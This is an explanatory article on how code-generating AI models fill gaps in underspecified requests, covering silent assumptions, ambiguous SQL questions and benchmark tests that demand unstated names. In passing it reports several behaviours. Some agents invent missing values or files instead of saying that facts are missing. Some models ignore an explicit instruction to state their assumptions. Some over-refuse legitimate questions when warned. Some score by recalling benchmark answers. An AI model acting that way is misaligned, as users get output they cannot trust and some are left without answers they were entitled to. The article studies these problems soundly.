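# Incomplete Instructions in AI Code Generation: How Models Fill In Missing Schemas, Versions and Boundary Conditions

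## What a request for code leaves out and how a model fills it

To get code from a large language model, a user describes what they want in ordinary language. This description, called the prompt, rarely settles everything the code must do. The model still has to produce a definite program, so it chooses an answer for whatever the prompt leaves open, usually without mentioning that there were other options.

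In a common interview exercise, a program receives a list of whole numbers and a target, and the prompt asks it to "find two numbers that add up to the target." *AssumptionMiner* (Wu, 2026) analyzes a seven-line answer from OpenAI's GPT-4o that makes several choices the prompt leaves open. The code returns the positions of the two numbers in the list rather than the numbers themselves. It returns only the first pair it finds, or an empty list if no pair exists. It searches with a hash map, a lookup table of the numbers seen so far, which is faster than comparing every pair but uses more memory.

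Any of these choices can cause problems. For the list 2, 7, 11, 15 and the target 9, the code returns [0, 1], because Python counts positions from zero, but a user who wanted the numbers themselves expected [2, 7]. A calling program that checks for `None`, Python's marker for "no value", will miss the empty list. Even the hash map, which looks like an internal detail, can change the answer. Given 3, 5, 5, 7 and the target 10, the hash map version finds the two fives first, while a program that tries every partner for the first number before moving to the second finds 3 and 7.

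### Gaps and silent assumptions

A prompt like this one is underspecified because several programs with different behaviour satisfy it equally well. *Underspecification does not imply Incoherence* (Richter and Papadakis, 2026) represents the feasible programs for a task description d as a set, I(d) = {P₁, P₂, …}. The program the user wants, P*, is one member of this set, but d does not identify which one. Only the user's intent does, meaning what the user wants the program to do, whether or not anyone wrote it down. The specification is the written part. Each thing it leaves open (the return value, the choice among several pairs, the no-pair case) is a gap.

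A silent assumption is a choice that fills a gap and that the model does not report. Wu, who uses the term "implicit assumption", sets three conditions:

1. The prompt does not state it.
2. The code behaves as if it were true.
3. At least one alternative also fits the prompt but would make a meaningfully different program. For Wu that means different observable behaviour on some input that the prompt does not rule out.

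The third condition excludes trivial details such as the names of loop variables. It is also slightly at odds with one of Wu's own categories, performance, since a change of algorithm often affects only speed and memory. Wu applied the scheme's six categories to 180 short Python tasks. Most tasks fall under several categories, so the shares add up to far more than 100%.

| Category | What the model has to settle | Share of tasks |
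|---|---|---|
| Input validation | What callers may pass in: empty lists, wrong types, out-of-range values | 86% |
| Error policy | How the code signals failure: an exception, a special return value, a silent default | 81% |
| Performance | Algorithm, data structure, caching | 76% |
| Data format | What the code returns, and in what shape | 75% |
| Persistence | Where data goes: memory, a file, a database | 4% |
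| Security | Password hashing, access control, rate limits | 3% |

The average task contained 3.8 assumptions, and every task had between two and five. Many of the 676 assumptions would have suited the user, so these counts don't measure mistakes. Excluding performance assumptions, for the reasons given above, lowers the average to about 2.9.

The figures are rough for other reasons too. GPT-4o compiled the list of assumptions, and two developers, one of them the paper's author, checked only those for the 30 tasks written for the study, rejecting two of 111 entries. The other 150 tasks came from public benchmarks of small, self-contained exercises, and none contained a persistence or security assumption. The low numbers at the bottom of the table therefore mostly reflect the choice of tasks. A request for a login system does involve security assumptions. In Wu's example, the generated code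 stores passwords with MD5, a broken hashing method, and functional tests would not catch the flaw.

When a request leaves four gaps, a model can guess well on each and still often get the program wrong. If each guess matches the user's intent nine times in ten and the guesses are independent, all four are right with probability 0.9⁴, or about 66%, so about a third of the programs contain at least one wrong guess. The guesses are probably not independent, because a user who wants the textbook version in one respect may well want it in the others, which would raise the figure. Without assuming independence, the probability that all four are right could be anywhere from 60%, if no program ever contains more than one wrong guess, to 90%, if the wrong guesses always occur in the same programs.

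### Why the model gives the usual answer

A model's default is the answer it tends to give when the prompt doesn't settle a question. Defaults lean towards the conventional, partly because of how these models learn.

During training, the model receives a passage up to some point and assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). Training then adjusts the model to give a higher probability to the token that actually came next. Over billions of passages, the average penalty for poor predictions, −Σ p log q, is smallest when the model's probabilities q equal the true frequencies p in the text. For example, if 80 of every 100 functions written in some context return positions and 20 return values (invented numbers), the penalty is smallest when the model gives positions a probability of 80%.

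To write code, the system picks a token using the model's probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats. If it always picks the most likely token, a common setting in experiments, a choice that 80% of programmers make appears in 100% of its answers. If it picks tokens at random in proportion to their probabilities, the less common choice appears in only a fifth of attempts.

Later training can add to the effect. Developers tune models on human ratings of their answers, and according to *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026), raters tend to favour answers that the untuned model was already likely to give, even when the answers are equally correct. Training on these ratings can therefore preserve a model's lean towards conventional answers. According to the same paper, tuning does not always narrow the range of answers, and some models' answers become too varied.

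*Embers of Autoregression* (2023) predicted from next-word training that models would be sensitive to how probable an answer is, even in tasks where probability should not matter. *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (2025) gives an example from GPT-4, which decoded 51% of messages in a simple cipher correctly when the answer was a likely sentence and 13% when it was an unlikely string of words. GPT-4 is several generations old, so the size of that gap is weak evidence about current models, though they too are first trained to predict the next word.

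An obvious candidate for the source of the default in the two-numbers request is "Two Sum", a problem on the interview practice website LeetCode. Doocs' *Two Sum* reproduces it with solutions in more than a dozen programming languages. The problem calls for indices, guarantees exactly one valid pair, and comes with a hash-table solution. GPT-4o's answer matches on all three. The match is less clear when no pair exists, because the problem excludes that case and the listed solutions handle it differently. The Rust and Swift versions return an empty list, the Python version returns `None`, and the Java version reads past the end of the array and crashes. GPT-4o, writing Python, returned an empty list. The resemblance doesn't prove where the default came from, and Wu lists why a model makes a particular assumption as an open question.

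Common answers can be wrong for a particular user. MathWorks, which makes the programming language MATLAB, hosts nearly the same puzzle, but its right answer for the list 2, 7, 11, 15 and target 9 is [1, 2], because MATLAB counts positions from one. How often an answer appears in the training data is decent evidence of what most people wanted, but not of how a particular user differs from them.

The same tendency appears in larger decisions. In *A Study of LLMs' Preferences for Libraries and Programming Languages*, Twist, Harman and colleagues (2025) gave eight models tasks that named no library. The models used NumPy, a popular library for numerical work, in answers to 192 of the 305 tasks whose reference solution did not use it. The prompts told the models to use some external library, which may have inflated the count, although the researchers saw similar preferences under looser wordings.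 For new projects in which speed was critical, the models chose Python 58% of the time and never chose Rust. These choices probably weren't considered advice, because when the researchers asked the models to rank the best technologies for each project, the rankings poorly predicted what the models then used.

Newer models still show this uniformity. *Precedent or Intent?* (Zhu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested four coding agents, which are models that read files, run commands and edit code over many steps. The agents ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Opus 4.8, gpt-5.6-sol and gpt-6-sol. Each had to add a function to a small web service from which the researchers had removed every relevant example. The task left one of six design choices open, such as whether to send an ID as a number or as text. The agents made the same choice in 359 of 360 runs.

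Zhu and colleagues point out that all six defaults are the most direct way to write the code. For example, the code sends the ID as stored and the data without a wrapper. Directness is a somewhat different explanation from frequency, but the two are hard to separate because direct code is presumably also common, and the experiment does not separate them.

A model's defaults also change with the wording of the prompt. Narula, Rafique and Bindschaedler (2026), in *The Invisible Lottery*, held 11 programming tasks constant and varied the words around them. For one task, walking through a tree of data, the share of programs using recursion (a function that calls itself) went from 0% when the prompt stressed saving memory to 89% when it stressed readability. That change is sensible, but irrelevant details (team names, project code names and colour themes) also shifted the choice of algorithm,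 by 26 percentage points on average. This average overstates the typical shift, since the median was zero. Chance also inflates the shifts, because each is the gap between the most extreme wordings in a group, with only five runs per wording. Still, nearly half of the combinations of model, task and irrelevant detail shifted by more than 15 points.

*What Prompts Don't Say* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) measured how often three models' defaults met requirements that the prompt left out. The tasks were explaining code, giving travel advice and writing product descriptions. The models reliably met 41.1% of the unstated requirements overall, 70.7% of those about format, and 22.9% of conditional ones, which apply only in certain cases. These numbers may not carry over to programming, but the pattern is what the frequency account would predict, because the defaults covered general habits more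 often than corner cases.

### Four responses to a gap

When a request leaves out a detail, a model can guess silently, or it can guess and say so, which takes the user a moment to read and gives them the chance to object. It can also look for the answer in the available files or ask the user.

Two studies of agent behaviour use similar categories. *How Specific Do I Need to Be?* (2026), on agents that carry out research, records whether the agent asked, stated an assumption and went ahead, or showed no sign of noticing that information was missing. *AgentHabit* (2026), on everyday tasks, also separates agents that ask and wait from those that ask while carrying on, and adds a category for agents that quietly leave out the part they lack information for. Neither scheme has a category for looking in the files, which in programming is often the easiest way to find the missing information.

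In the second half of the experiment by Zhu and colleagues, the web service already contained six functions written in the opposite style to the agents' default. The agents followed the existing code in 359 of 360 runs, dropping a preference that had looked almost absolute. When given three example files, they followed them in 347 of 360 runs if the files dealt with the same kind of record as the new function, but in only 13 of 360 if the files dealt with a neighbouring kind. Existing code also shows only what an earlier programmer did, so an agent that copies it faithfully will get it wrong if the user now wants something else.

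Sometimes the files don't contain the answer. *The Working Set of a Coding Agent* (2026) describes a trial in which researchers withheld every fact the task required, then recorded whether the agent stopped and reported that it could not proceed. Claude Opus did this in all eight of its runs, Fable in six, Sonnet in two, Haiku in one and GPT-5 in none. The samples are small, and GPT-5 ran inside different software from the rest, but a range from eight to zero is hard to explain by chance. Agents that continue without the facts they need leave placeholders or invent values. In a related trial, one agent created all eight missing files itself.

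A model that asks a clarifying question can still ask about the wrong thing. For *BASIS* (2026), experienced programmers read real conversations between users and coding agents and picked out cases in which the instruction fell short of what the job needed. The agents followed the instruction literally in about 46.8% of these cases. In 34.0%, they asked a question but still accepted the user's mistaken understanding of the problem. They spotted the gap and acted on it in only 19.1%.

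### Hidden tests and pass@k

To count wrong guesses automatically, researchers usually use hidden tests. They run the program on inputs the model has not seen and compare the results with the expected ones. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021) established this approach with HumanEval, a benchmark of 164 hand-written Python problems with an average of 7.7 tests each. A program counts as correct only if it passes every test for its problem. Earlier work had often compared the program's text with a reference solution, which penalises correct code that is written differently.

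The score is normally pass@k, the chance that at least one of k generated programs passes all the tests. To estimate it, researchers generate a larger number of programs, n, for each problem and count those that pass, c. Then

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. The fraction is the chance that a random draw of k programs contains only failures. With ten programs of which three pass, pass@1 is 1 − 7/10, or 30%, and pass@5 is 1 − 21/252, or about 92%. Benchmarks report the average over all problems. Codex, the model that Chen and colleagues were introducing, solved 28.8% of HumanEval with one attempt per problem and 70.2% with a hundred.

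Gaps in the prompt make these scores harder to interpret. If no test covers a gap, every way of filling it passes. Narula and colleagues criticize pass@k for recording only whether a program passes, which hides changes of algorithm. Imperial College London's *The Specification Spectrum* raises a related concern about everyday work, where the developer and the model may both miss the same edge case, so the tests pass but the code stays broken. More tests help, and HumanEval+, an extended version of the benchmark, adds roughly 764 per problem, according to *Compound Prompt Constraints in LLM Code Generation* (2026).

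But a test can also enforce a choice that the prompt never stated. Suppose the hidden test for the two-numbers request expects the values [2, 7]. GPT-4o's program returns the positions [0, 1] and fails, although the request allowed either, and the failure is scored the same way as a bug. Generating more programs helps only if some of them follow a different reading of the request, and Richter and Papadakis find that models frequently repeat a single wrong reading. If all n programs return positions, c is zero, and so is pass@k for every k.

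## Missing data definitions: database questions with two correct answers

A text-to-SQL system turns a question in ordinary language into a query in SQL, the standard language for retrieving data from a database. The database runs the query and returns a number or a table, which many users accept without reading the SQL.

Suppose a company rents out two films for $6 each, one for two days and the other for six, and a manager asks for the average rental price per day. The manager could want either of two figures. Averaging the films' daily prices, $3 and $1, gives $2.00. Dividing the average price, $6, by the average rental length, four days, gives $1.50. The second figure is lower because it weights each day equally instead of each film, so the longer rental, which has the lower daily price, counts for more.

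The example comes from *Text-to-SQL Models Make Choices Without Saying So* (Xu, Lin and Ma, 2026), which tested the request on two Anthropic models, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, and two OpenAI models, GPT-6 Sol and the smaller GPT-6 Luna. In the sample film database it used, the two methods give different results for every age rating (67 cents and 60 cents for films rated G). All four models averaged the films' daily prices. Sonnet and Luna mentioned that there was a choice, and only Sonnet also gave the other figure.

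The order of averaging has mattered in real research. An influential study of public debt averaged economic growth within each country and then across countries, so a country with one year of high debt counted as much as a country with many. Later researchers corrected the data, counted each year equally, and found that growth in high-debt countries averaged 2.2% a year instead of −0.1%. The data corrections may account for part of that change.

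### What a model can compute and what it reports

A model that returns only $2.00 may be unable to calculate the other figure, or it may be able to but not offer it. To distinguish these cases, Xu and colleagues wrote sets of three requests that differ in one phrase. For the films, the two specific requests are for the average of each film's daily price and for the average price divided by the average duration. The third, open request is for the "average rental price per day", which could mean either. A wrong answer to either specific request is a failure to compute. A model that gets both right but gives only one reading of the open request has failed to report. The specific requests also show whether a model makes the opposite mistake of treating a request as ambiguous when its wording is clear.

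All three requests came with the same prompt, with instructions to state any important assumption about something the request left open and to supply SQL for other interpretations. A model that made such an assumption without stating it therefore went against an explicit instruction.

The researchers wanted gaps that people really leave, so they started from BIRD and Spider, two widely used text-to-SQL benchmarks. If a model failed a benchmark question but succeeded when given an exact description of the reference query, the question's wording had caused the failure, sometimes by leaving a choice open. The team's software, SpecBridge, then built new requests around similar choices on 12 databases. Two of the researchers reviewed 307 sets without seeing any model's answers, and 204 remained after this review and a check against real benchmark queries.

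The models answered between 80% and 98% of specific requests correctly but were much worse at reporting that an open request had two readings. Among the sets in which a model got both specific requests right, Sonnet returned both readings of the open request 58% of the time, Sol 48%, Haiku 31% and Luna 15%. The models named the choice in 38–70% of all 204 sets. In 72–94% of the sets where a model missed a reading, it computed that reading correctly when asked for it directly. Each model called a settled choice open at most once in 204 specific requests.

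How often models gave both readings depended heavily on the type of gap. They often did so when a request mentioned a value "as the cutoff", which raises the question of whether the value itself counts. They did worst on ties. A request for the top ten telescopes by signals detected can return exactly ten rows, cutting through a tie for tenth place, or 51 rows if it keeps every tied telescope. No model returned both readings for more than one of the tie sets. Models also had trouble with counts. For one group of events in a student club's database, counting attendance records gives 297 "attendees", while counting different people gives 30. Sonnet gave both figures, but the other three models picked one without saying so. In these tie and counting requests, the choice appears only in the details of the SQL, not in the wording of the request.

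The pattern also holds, though less strongly, on AMBROSIA, a benchmark of deliberately ambiguous questions about synthetic databases. The models could compute 49–66% of the readings they missed there, so inability explains more of the failures.

### Which column, and in what form

The rental request names its data clearly and leaves the calculation open. In other cases, the user's words fit several columns, or one column in several forms. Zhu and Choi (2026), in *Human-Level Text-to-SQL via Reinforcement Learning on Verified Data, Without Pipeline Engineering*, trained the open-weight model Kimi-K2.6 until it scored 93–94% on two corrected versions of BIRD, then examined the 64 failures that remained. They attributed 44 to questions with more than one reasonable reading and 20 to the model. These are some of the 44:

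| Phrase in the question | Reference answer | Model's answer |
|---|---|---|
| The driver with the most points | Uses a `points` column that holds points per race | Uses another `points` column that holds running totals |
| Fresno schools | Schools in Fresno County | Schools in the city of Fresno |
| The recorded lap time | A whole number of milliseconds | Text that a person can read as a time |
| Posts tagged "humor" | Posts with that tag alone | Posts with that tag, with or without others |
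| The ratio of in-patients to outpatients | A percentage | A plain ratio |

The size of the error varies a lot. The two lap times carry the same information, but a program written for numbers may crash when it receives text. An ambiguous place name can change which rows the query returns. Xu and colleagues found that a BIRD question about schools in Riverside returns six rows if the query searches school districts, seven if it searches cities and 60 if it searches counties.

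Data types can also cause errors even when the question is clear. Spider's car database stores miles per gallon as text, and text sorts character by character, so "9" ranks above "40". A query for the most economical car has to convert the column to numbers first, or it may return the wrong car without an error message.

Zhu and Choi judged their own model's failures, so a loose definition of ambiguity would make the model look better. The 64 cases cover only 43 different questions, because many appear in both versions of the benchmark. Of the 20 failures they blamed on the model, 12 involved a condition that the schema or data required but that was missing from the question. For example, the model failed to exclude rows that were not schools from a table of schools. It could have identified these conditions by checking the database carefully.

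Generating several answers does not reliably produce both readings of an ambiguous question. *Semantic-aware Decoding for Diverse Text-to-SQL under Schema Ambiguity* (Jiang, Mitsopoulou and colleagues, 2026) gives the example "Show German books", which could mean books by German authors or from German publishers. The next table name in the query determines the reading, and one name often has nearly all the probability. The researchers tested this on AmbiQT, a benchmark made by editing Spider's databases so that each question fits two parts of the schema. Five random samples from the 27-billion-parameter model Qwen3.6 included both readings for only 21% of the questions about columns.

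Their remedy changes the scores from which the model picks its next token. It raises each alternative table or column name by

boost = α × (gap between the top two scores) × similarity

where similarity, between 0 and 1, measures how close the alternative is in meaning to the model's favourite, and α is a constant below 1. The boost is always smaller than the gap, so the favourite stays first while related names move up behind it. The researchers combined this with beam search, which develops several partial answers in parallel. Both readings then appeared among the first five answers for 47% of the column questions, against 32% with ordinary beam search. Some of that gain came from other changes, such as removing duplicate answers. More than half of the questions still lacked at least one reading.

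### When the schema has no answer

*ABISS* (Sullutrone, Sala and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes ambiguous questions from unanswerable ones. It defines f(q, D, K) as the set of valid queries for a question q, given a database D and any extra knowledge K, such as a company's definitions. A question is ambiguous if this set contains at least two queries that could return different results, and unanswerable if the set is empty.

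In one university database, a request for students' emails is ambiguous because the schema has both a personal and an institutional address. A request for administrative staff is unanswerable because no table holds staff. A request for the professors who teach a course is also unanswerable, though less obviously, because the database has tables of teachers and courses but nothing that links them. A request for "students in my department" counts as ambiguous because the user can resolve it by naming the department.

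A model should ask for clarification when a question is ambiguous and explain what data is missing when a question is unanswerable. Sullutrone and colleagues tested eight open models in conversations with simulated users. When the models first had to classify the question themselves, they asked for clarification in only 41% of the conversations about ambiguous questions. When the researchers supplied the correct category, the models asked in over 99%. Even then, they wrote correct SQL for only 32% of the ambiguous questions based on BIRD databases, compared with 18% when they classified the questions themselves. The benchmark probably lowers those scores, because two experts who checked a small sample accepted only 75% of its reference queries.

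*PremiseSQL* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2026) offers more direct evidence about absent columns. It tested 16 models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, on 1,800 questions that each contained a deliberate flaw. With ordinary instructions to write SQL, the models noticed 32% of the flaws on average, and the best, Opus 5.5, noticed 49%. A warning that the question might contain errors raised the average to 67%.

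The breakdown by type of flaw covers only the runs with the warning. In those runs, the models noticed 59% of the cases in which the schema lacked a table, column or relation that the question needed, compared with 92% of the cases in which the question openly contradicted the schema and 24% of those in which the wording was ambiguous. Without the warning, they probably overlooked more of the missing pieces of schema.

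*Query Carefully* (2025) reports a similar ranking, with higher scores at the top. Its system gave the open model Llama 3.3 70B explicit rules for when not to answer and examples of unanswerable questions. On a biomedical database, the system detected missing columns almost perfectly but scored only 0.3 on questions that fit several columns. It seems to be easier to notice that a column is missing than that several could fit, at least when the instructions tell the model to look for such problems.

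Models that miss the flaw usually write a query anyway. Lin and colleagues show how a model asked about a "person with id 5" can look up an actor instead, without saying so. They analyzed 8,000 failures and found that 73% involved an unstated assumption like this, such as an unsupported meaning or a stand-in value. The sample left out questions with missing schema elements, so we can't tell from it how often a model replaces an absent column with a similar one.

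Such a replacement would be hard for a user to spot. *Never the Number* (2026) describes a product whose developers tried a fine-tuned text-to-SQL model but kept their rule-based system at its core. One concern was that a well-written query on a plausible but wrong column can return a number of about the right size, which looks the same on screen as a correct answer.

However, warnings also made the models refuse more often when Lin and colleagues gave them the 1,800 original questions, without the added flaws. The models wrote SQL for 99% of these under ordinary instructions and 90% under the mild warning. When the prompt falsely asserted that the question was flawed, the figure dropped to 52%, and one large model, Qwen3.5-397B, answered almost none. Some of these refusals may have been reasonable, because the originals come from BIRD and Spider, whose questions often leave details unspecified.

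### One reference answer per question

BIRD and Spider have one reference query for each question, and a model's query counts as correct only if it returns the same result. Xu and colleagues found 664 BIRD questions whose wording left a choice open and rewrote each reference query to follow the other reading. The result changed for 156 of them, about one in ten questions in BIRD's development set.

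They then ran the four models on questions of this kind and kept the 79 for which two authors confirmed that both readings were valid. Of the 316 answers, 80 (25%) matched BIRD's reference. Another 99 matched the second reading, and counting those as correct raises accuracy to 57%. Because these questions make up about 5% of the development set, accepting both readings would raise a model's overall BIRD score by less than two points. But on these questions, a model gets credit only if it guesses the reading used in the reference, whether or not it explains its choice.

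In one of the 156 cases, the question asks how many accounts in North Bohemia have made a transaction with a certain bank. BIRD's reference counts matching rows and returns 2,260, while counting each account once gives 55. The larger figure is hard to defend as a number of accounts, so one could reasonably call the reference a mistake rather than a second reading.

Zhu and Choi take that stricter view. Their team checked about 2,500 BIRD training questions by hand and changed 52% of the reference queries. They counted it as an error when a query kept duplicates or dropped tied rows, whereas Xu and colleagues often see an open choice. Experts disagree, then, about which questions are incomplete. On either view, BIRD's scoring rejects some good answers.

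These conventions can also affect what a model learns. Zhu and Choi found that a model trained on the uncorrected questions removed duplicates correctly in only five of the 30 problems that required it. Training Kimi-K2.6 on the original BIRD questions lowered its accuracy on the two corrected test sets by 7 and 5 percentage points, while training on the much smaller corrected set raised it by about the same amounts.

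The conventions are not consistent across benchmarks. Xu and colleagues report that when a question asks for the highest or lowest value, the reference queries that BIRD's and Spider's own authors wrote return a single row more than 90% of the time. Spider also includes questions from two older datasets about geography and restaurants, where the reference queries return a single row in only 21 of 247 cases. A model that always returns one row will therefore appear more accurate on the first group of questions than on the second.

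Models also don't follow one convention everywhere. In the new request sets about ties and counting, 76–91% of their main answers used the reading that is usual in BIRD and Spider. That reading also needs simpler SQL, so it is again hard to tell whether habit or simplicity explains the choice. But on the tie and counting questions among the 79 from BIRD, 90 answers took the other reading and only 37 matched the reference. A user who knows a model's usual default still can't be sure which reading a particular number reflects.

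### Answering every reading

A company can close some gaps in advance by writing down how to calculate each measure, and several database products support such shared definitions. These definitions cover what the company foresaw, usually the formula and what to count, but Xu and colleagues note that they leave open how to handle ties and other details of a single request.

Some products turn to the user to fill the remaining gaps. Snowflake's Cortex Analyst declines to answer questions it considers ambiguous and suggests alternatives, and Databricks' Genie asks a clarifying question if the people who set it up told it to. *AmbiSQL* (Ding, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes a more elaborate system from Alibaba that writes multiple-choice questions. In one example, a user wants to know how many racing drivers born after the end of the Vietnam War "have been ranked 2". The system offers two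 dates for the end of the war, March 29, 1973 and April 30, 1975, and asks which column "ranked 2" refers to. The user can also skip a question or type a different answer. The system then checks the clarified request for new ambiguities before writing any SQL. The paper demonstrates the system on 40 selected questions and gives no accuracy figures.

Asking makes the user wait for an answer. Xu and colleagues propose a method, Decide-Then-Answer, that answers first:

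1. One call to the model lists the possible readings and writes out each one as a complete request with a single meaning.
2. If there is only one reading, a second call answers it and the process ends.
3. Otherwise, the model answers each reading in a separate call, up to a maximum of four.
4. The system runs all the queries, drops any that fail and merges identical results.
5. The user sees the first answer, with the others as alternatives.
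6. If the user picks an alternative, the system keeps the original request and adds one clause, such as "Divide the average price by the average duration."

The last step adds a clause to the request, whereas the common practice is to have a model rewrite the whole request. In a test with 363 readings, adding a clause led to correct SQL 81% of the time. Two rewriting methods scored 8.5 and 10.5 points lower. The rewritten requests usually kept the user's choice but lost something else, such as a formula or an output column.

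The researchers tested the first five steps with Sonnet and Sol. Decide-Then-Answer returned every reading for 63 percentage points more of the open requests than a system that gives a single answer, and for 29 points more of AMBROSIA's ambiguous questions. This comparison favors the method, because a single answer can't contain two readings and so scores zero on the open requests. A fairer comparison is with one prompt that asks the model for all readings at once. With both models' results pooled, Decide-Then-Answer returned every reading for 63% of the open requests, against 50% for that prompt, and for 38% of the AMBROSIA questions, against 24%.

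The method did little harm when requests were already specific. Its first step wrongly treated 10–14% of them as ambiguous, so some users would get alternatives they didn't need. But the share of returned queries that were correct was about the same as for a single answer on AMBROSIA, and 4.4 points higher on the request sets. The method makes 2.5 to 3.1 model calls per request on average, instead of one.

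In simulated conversations on AMBROSIA, the method needed 35 fewer user turns per 100 requests than asking a clarifying question. On the request sets, it needed 41 fewer. The simulated user always recognized the intended interpretation, but a busy analyst might take the first number shown and ignore the rest. The researchers leave a study of analysts' responses for future work.

The method also missed at least one reading for more than 60% of AMBROSIA's ambiguous questions. The request sets vary only one choice at a time, but real requests can leave several open at once, as Wu's short Python tasks did. Three independent gaps with two options each produce eight readings, twice as many as Decide-Then-Answer will answer.

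## Missing names: correct fixes rejected because a test expects an unstated name

BIRD and Spider reject a query based on a different interpretation of the question than the reference query. Benchmarks for coding agents can reject a working program for an even smaller difference, such as the name of one function.

Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *SWE-bench*, built the best-known of these benchmarks from the public records of 12 popular Python projects. The projects keep their code on the website GitHub, where users report bugs and request features by opening an "issue". A developer can answer with a pull request, a proposed change that often contains both a fix and new tests for it. If the project's maintainers accept the pull request, they merge it into the code. The researchers turned these records into tasks in three steps:

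1. They collected about 90,000 pull requests.
2. They kept the merged ones that resolved an issue and changed the project's tests.
3. They ran the new tests with and without the fix, and kept a pull request only if at least one test failed without it and passed with it.

This left 2,294 tasks. In each, the model receives the issue text and the code from before the fix, then writes its own change, called a patch. The patch must pass the hidden tests, which include the new tests and older ones that check whether existing features still work.

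The developer who wrote the new tests knew what names the fix used, but the model sees only the issue. The third step does not remove this problem, because a test that calls a function the fix adds will fail without the fix and pass with it. *SWE-Factory* (2025), which describes a system for building such benchmarks automatically, calls these cases "error2pass" and recommends leaving them out because they can make models look less capable than they are.

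### A missing function and two missing issues

OpenAI's February 2026 audit, *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities*, describes one such case, pylint-4551. The task comes from pylint, a tool for checking Python code that includes pyreverse, a program for drawing diagrams of a project's classes. A user complained that pyreverse ignored type hints, which state what type of value a variable should hold. For the code `a: str = None`, the user wanted the diagram to show something like `a : String`.

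The developer's fix added a function called `get_annotation`, which a test file imports from `pylint.pyreverse.utils`. The issue does not mention this function. A model could put the same logic in a function called `read_type_hint`, or add it to existing code, and the diagrams would be correct. But the test file's import of `get_annotation` would fail with an error, so none of the tests in that file would run. The same would happen if the function had the right name but was in a different module.

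Tests can also depend on how a function delivers its result. *Arctic-SWE* (2026) describes a task in which a program's help text left out one option. A fix that added the option to the printed text failed because the test required the function to return the text instead. Developers also train models on such tasks, and the correct fix would then earn no reward.

The hidden tests for sympy-18199 cover three issues, but the prompt contains the text of only one, so it leaves out much more than a name. That issue concerns `nthroot_mod`, a function in the mathematics library SymPy that looks for numbers x such that xⁿ and a leave the same remainder when divided by p. If a is a multiple of p, then x = 0 is a solution, but the function failed to return it. The pull request fixed all three issues and extended the function to values of p that are not prime. OpenAI found that models often made the described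 fix correctly and then failed the tests for the other two issues.

In the pylint task, a model can build what the user asked for and still fail because of the name it chose for one part. In the SymPy task, the missing work was not part of the request, and a careful developer who read only the prompt would probably have stopped at the same point. *PAIChecker* (Wang, Xu and He, 2026) found 12 tasks in SWE-bench Verified in which the pull request resolved several issues but the prompt described only one. Human reviewers had already screened the 500 tasks in that set for problems like this.

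### How many tasks have this problem

OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) describes how 93 developers screened 1,699 of the original SWE-bench tasks, with three reviewers for each. At least one reviewer found the tests unfair to valid solutions in 61.1% of the tasks, and the issue underspecified in 38.3%. The tests for one rejected task required a warning with the exact wording that the project's developers had agreed on in the pull request discussion, which the model could not see.

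OpenAI's *SWE-bench Annotation Instructions* told the reviewers to look for tests that rely on a new function, variable name or error message missing from the issue, but the pylint task still passed the review.

For the February 2026 audit, OpenAI selected 138 Verified problems that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six software engineers reviewed each problem, and another team rechecked anything they flagged. The reviews found serious flaws in 59.4% of the problems. In 35.5%, the tests enforced details of the code that the prompt didn't state, as in the pylint case. In 18.8%, they checked functionality that the prompt didn't mention, as in the SymPy case. The other 5.1% had miscellaneous flaws.

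The 59.4% describes only the 138 problems OpenAI audited, which it chose because a strong model had trouble with them. Unfair tests are one cause of such trouble, so the figure doesn't apply to the whole benchmark. It amounts to about 82 problems, or 16% of the full 500. The true share may be higher, because the audit skipped the other 362 problems, and a model that solves one of those consistently may still be guessing an unstated detail that matches its default.

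Other estimates for Verified range from about 5% to 23%. Epoch AI, a research group, put the share of invalid tasks at roughly 5–10%. Wang and colleagues found a mismatch between issue and pull request in 13.6% of tasks. *Spec-Test Coverage Gap* (Aggarwal and Hu, 2026) used two AI models to judge whether the tests would reject some reasonable, correct fix, and both models flagged 23% of the tasks. This standard is strict because it counts a test as unfair even if most developers would make the choice it requires.

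Aggarwal and Hu then checked the judgments by running code. They took 2,186 patches that leading agents had submitted for the flagged tasks and that had failed only the tests for the fix itself. Claude Opus 5.5 loosened those tests to accept other reasonable fixes, and 61% of the patches passed. Loosening any test lets more patches through, so for comparison the researchers also had the model loosen tests that neither judge had flagged, and 29% passed. The difference suggests that the original tests rejected many correct fixes, but 61% is an upper bound because some loosened tests would accept wrong answers and the researchers read only a small sample of the patches.

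### Correct guesses from memory

Some models pass these tests despite the missing information. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that its staff had considered almost impossible. In one of them, django-14725, the tests require a new `edit_only` parameter in the web framework Django, but the prompt doesn't explicitly ask for it. GPT-5.2 wrote in its reasoning, "There is also `edit_only` parameter maybe added around 4.1 or 4.2." Django 4.1 did add the parameter, and the model apparently remembered it from the public release notes.

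Contamination means that a model's training data contains a benchmark's problems or answers. It makes a correct guess hard to interpret, because the model may have seen the answer rather than understood the request. If two models understood the Django issue equally well, the one that had seen more of Django's later history would score higher. Aggarwal and Hu point out that an agent that passes a test of an unstated detail may have guessed it, inferred it from the project's files or recalled it from training.

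Recall seems to be common on Verified. In *Schrödinger's Code Repository*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026) showed several models each issue piece by piece, without the code, and had experts check the answers for details not yet in the prompt. Every model produced such details for more than 65% of the tasks. That figure includes naming the right file or function, which a model familiar with Django might work out without having seen the fix. But each model also recalled specifics of the patch or the tests for more than 18% of the tasks, which is harder to explain as inference.

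To test how much agents rely on familiar names, the same researchers disguised the repositories without changing what the code did, for example by renaming Django's `QuerySet` to `LedgerSuite`. Of the four disguises, renaming lowered success the most. All four together cut the success rate by 6.0 to 14.4 percentage points, depending on the model. On tasks newer than the models, the disguises did not lower success, though the agents needed more steps. This suggests the losses on Verified came from removing familiar cues, not from making the tasks harder in general.

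### Adding the names to the prompt

After the February audit, OpenAI stopped reporting Verified scores and recommended *SWE-Bench Pro* (Deng, Da and colleagues, 2025), a newer benchmark designed partly to close such gaps. Its tasks come from more projects and involve larger changes. People rewrote each issue and added a list of requirements based on the hidden tests. Where the tests need particular names, an "interface" section lists them.

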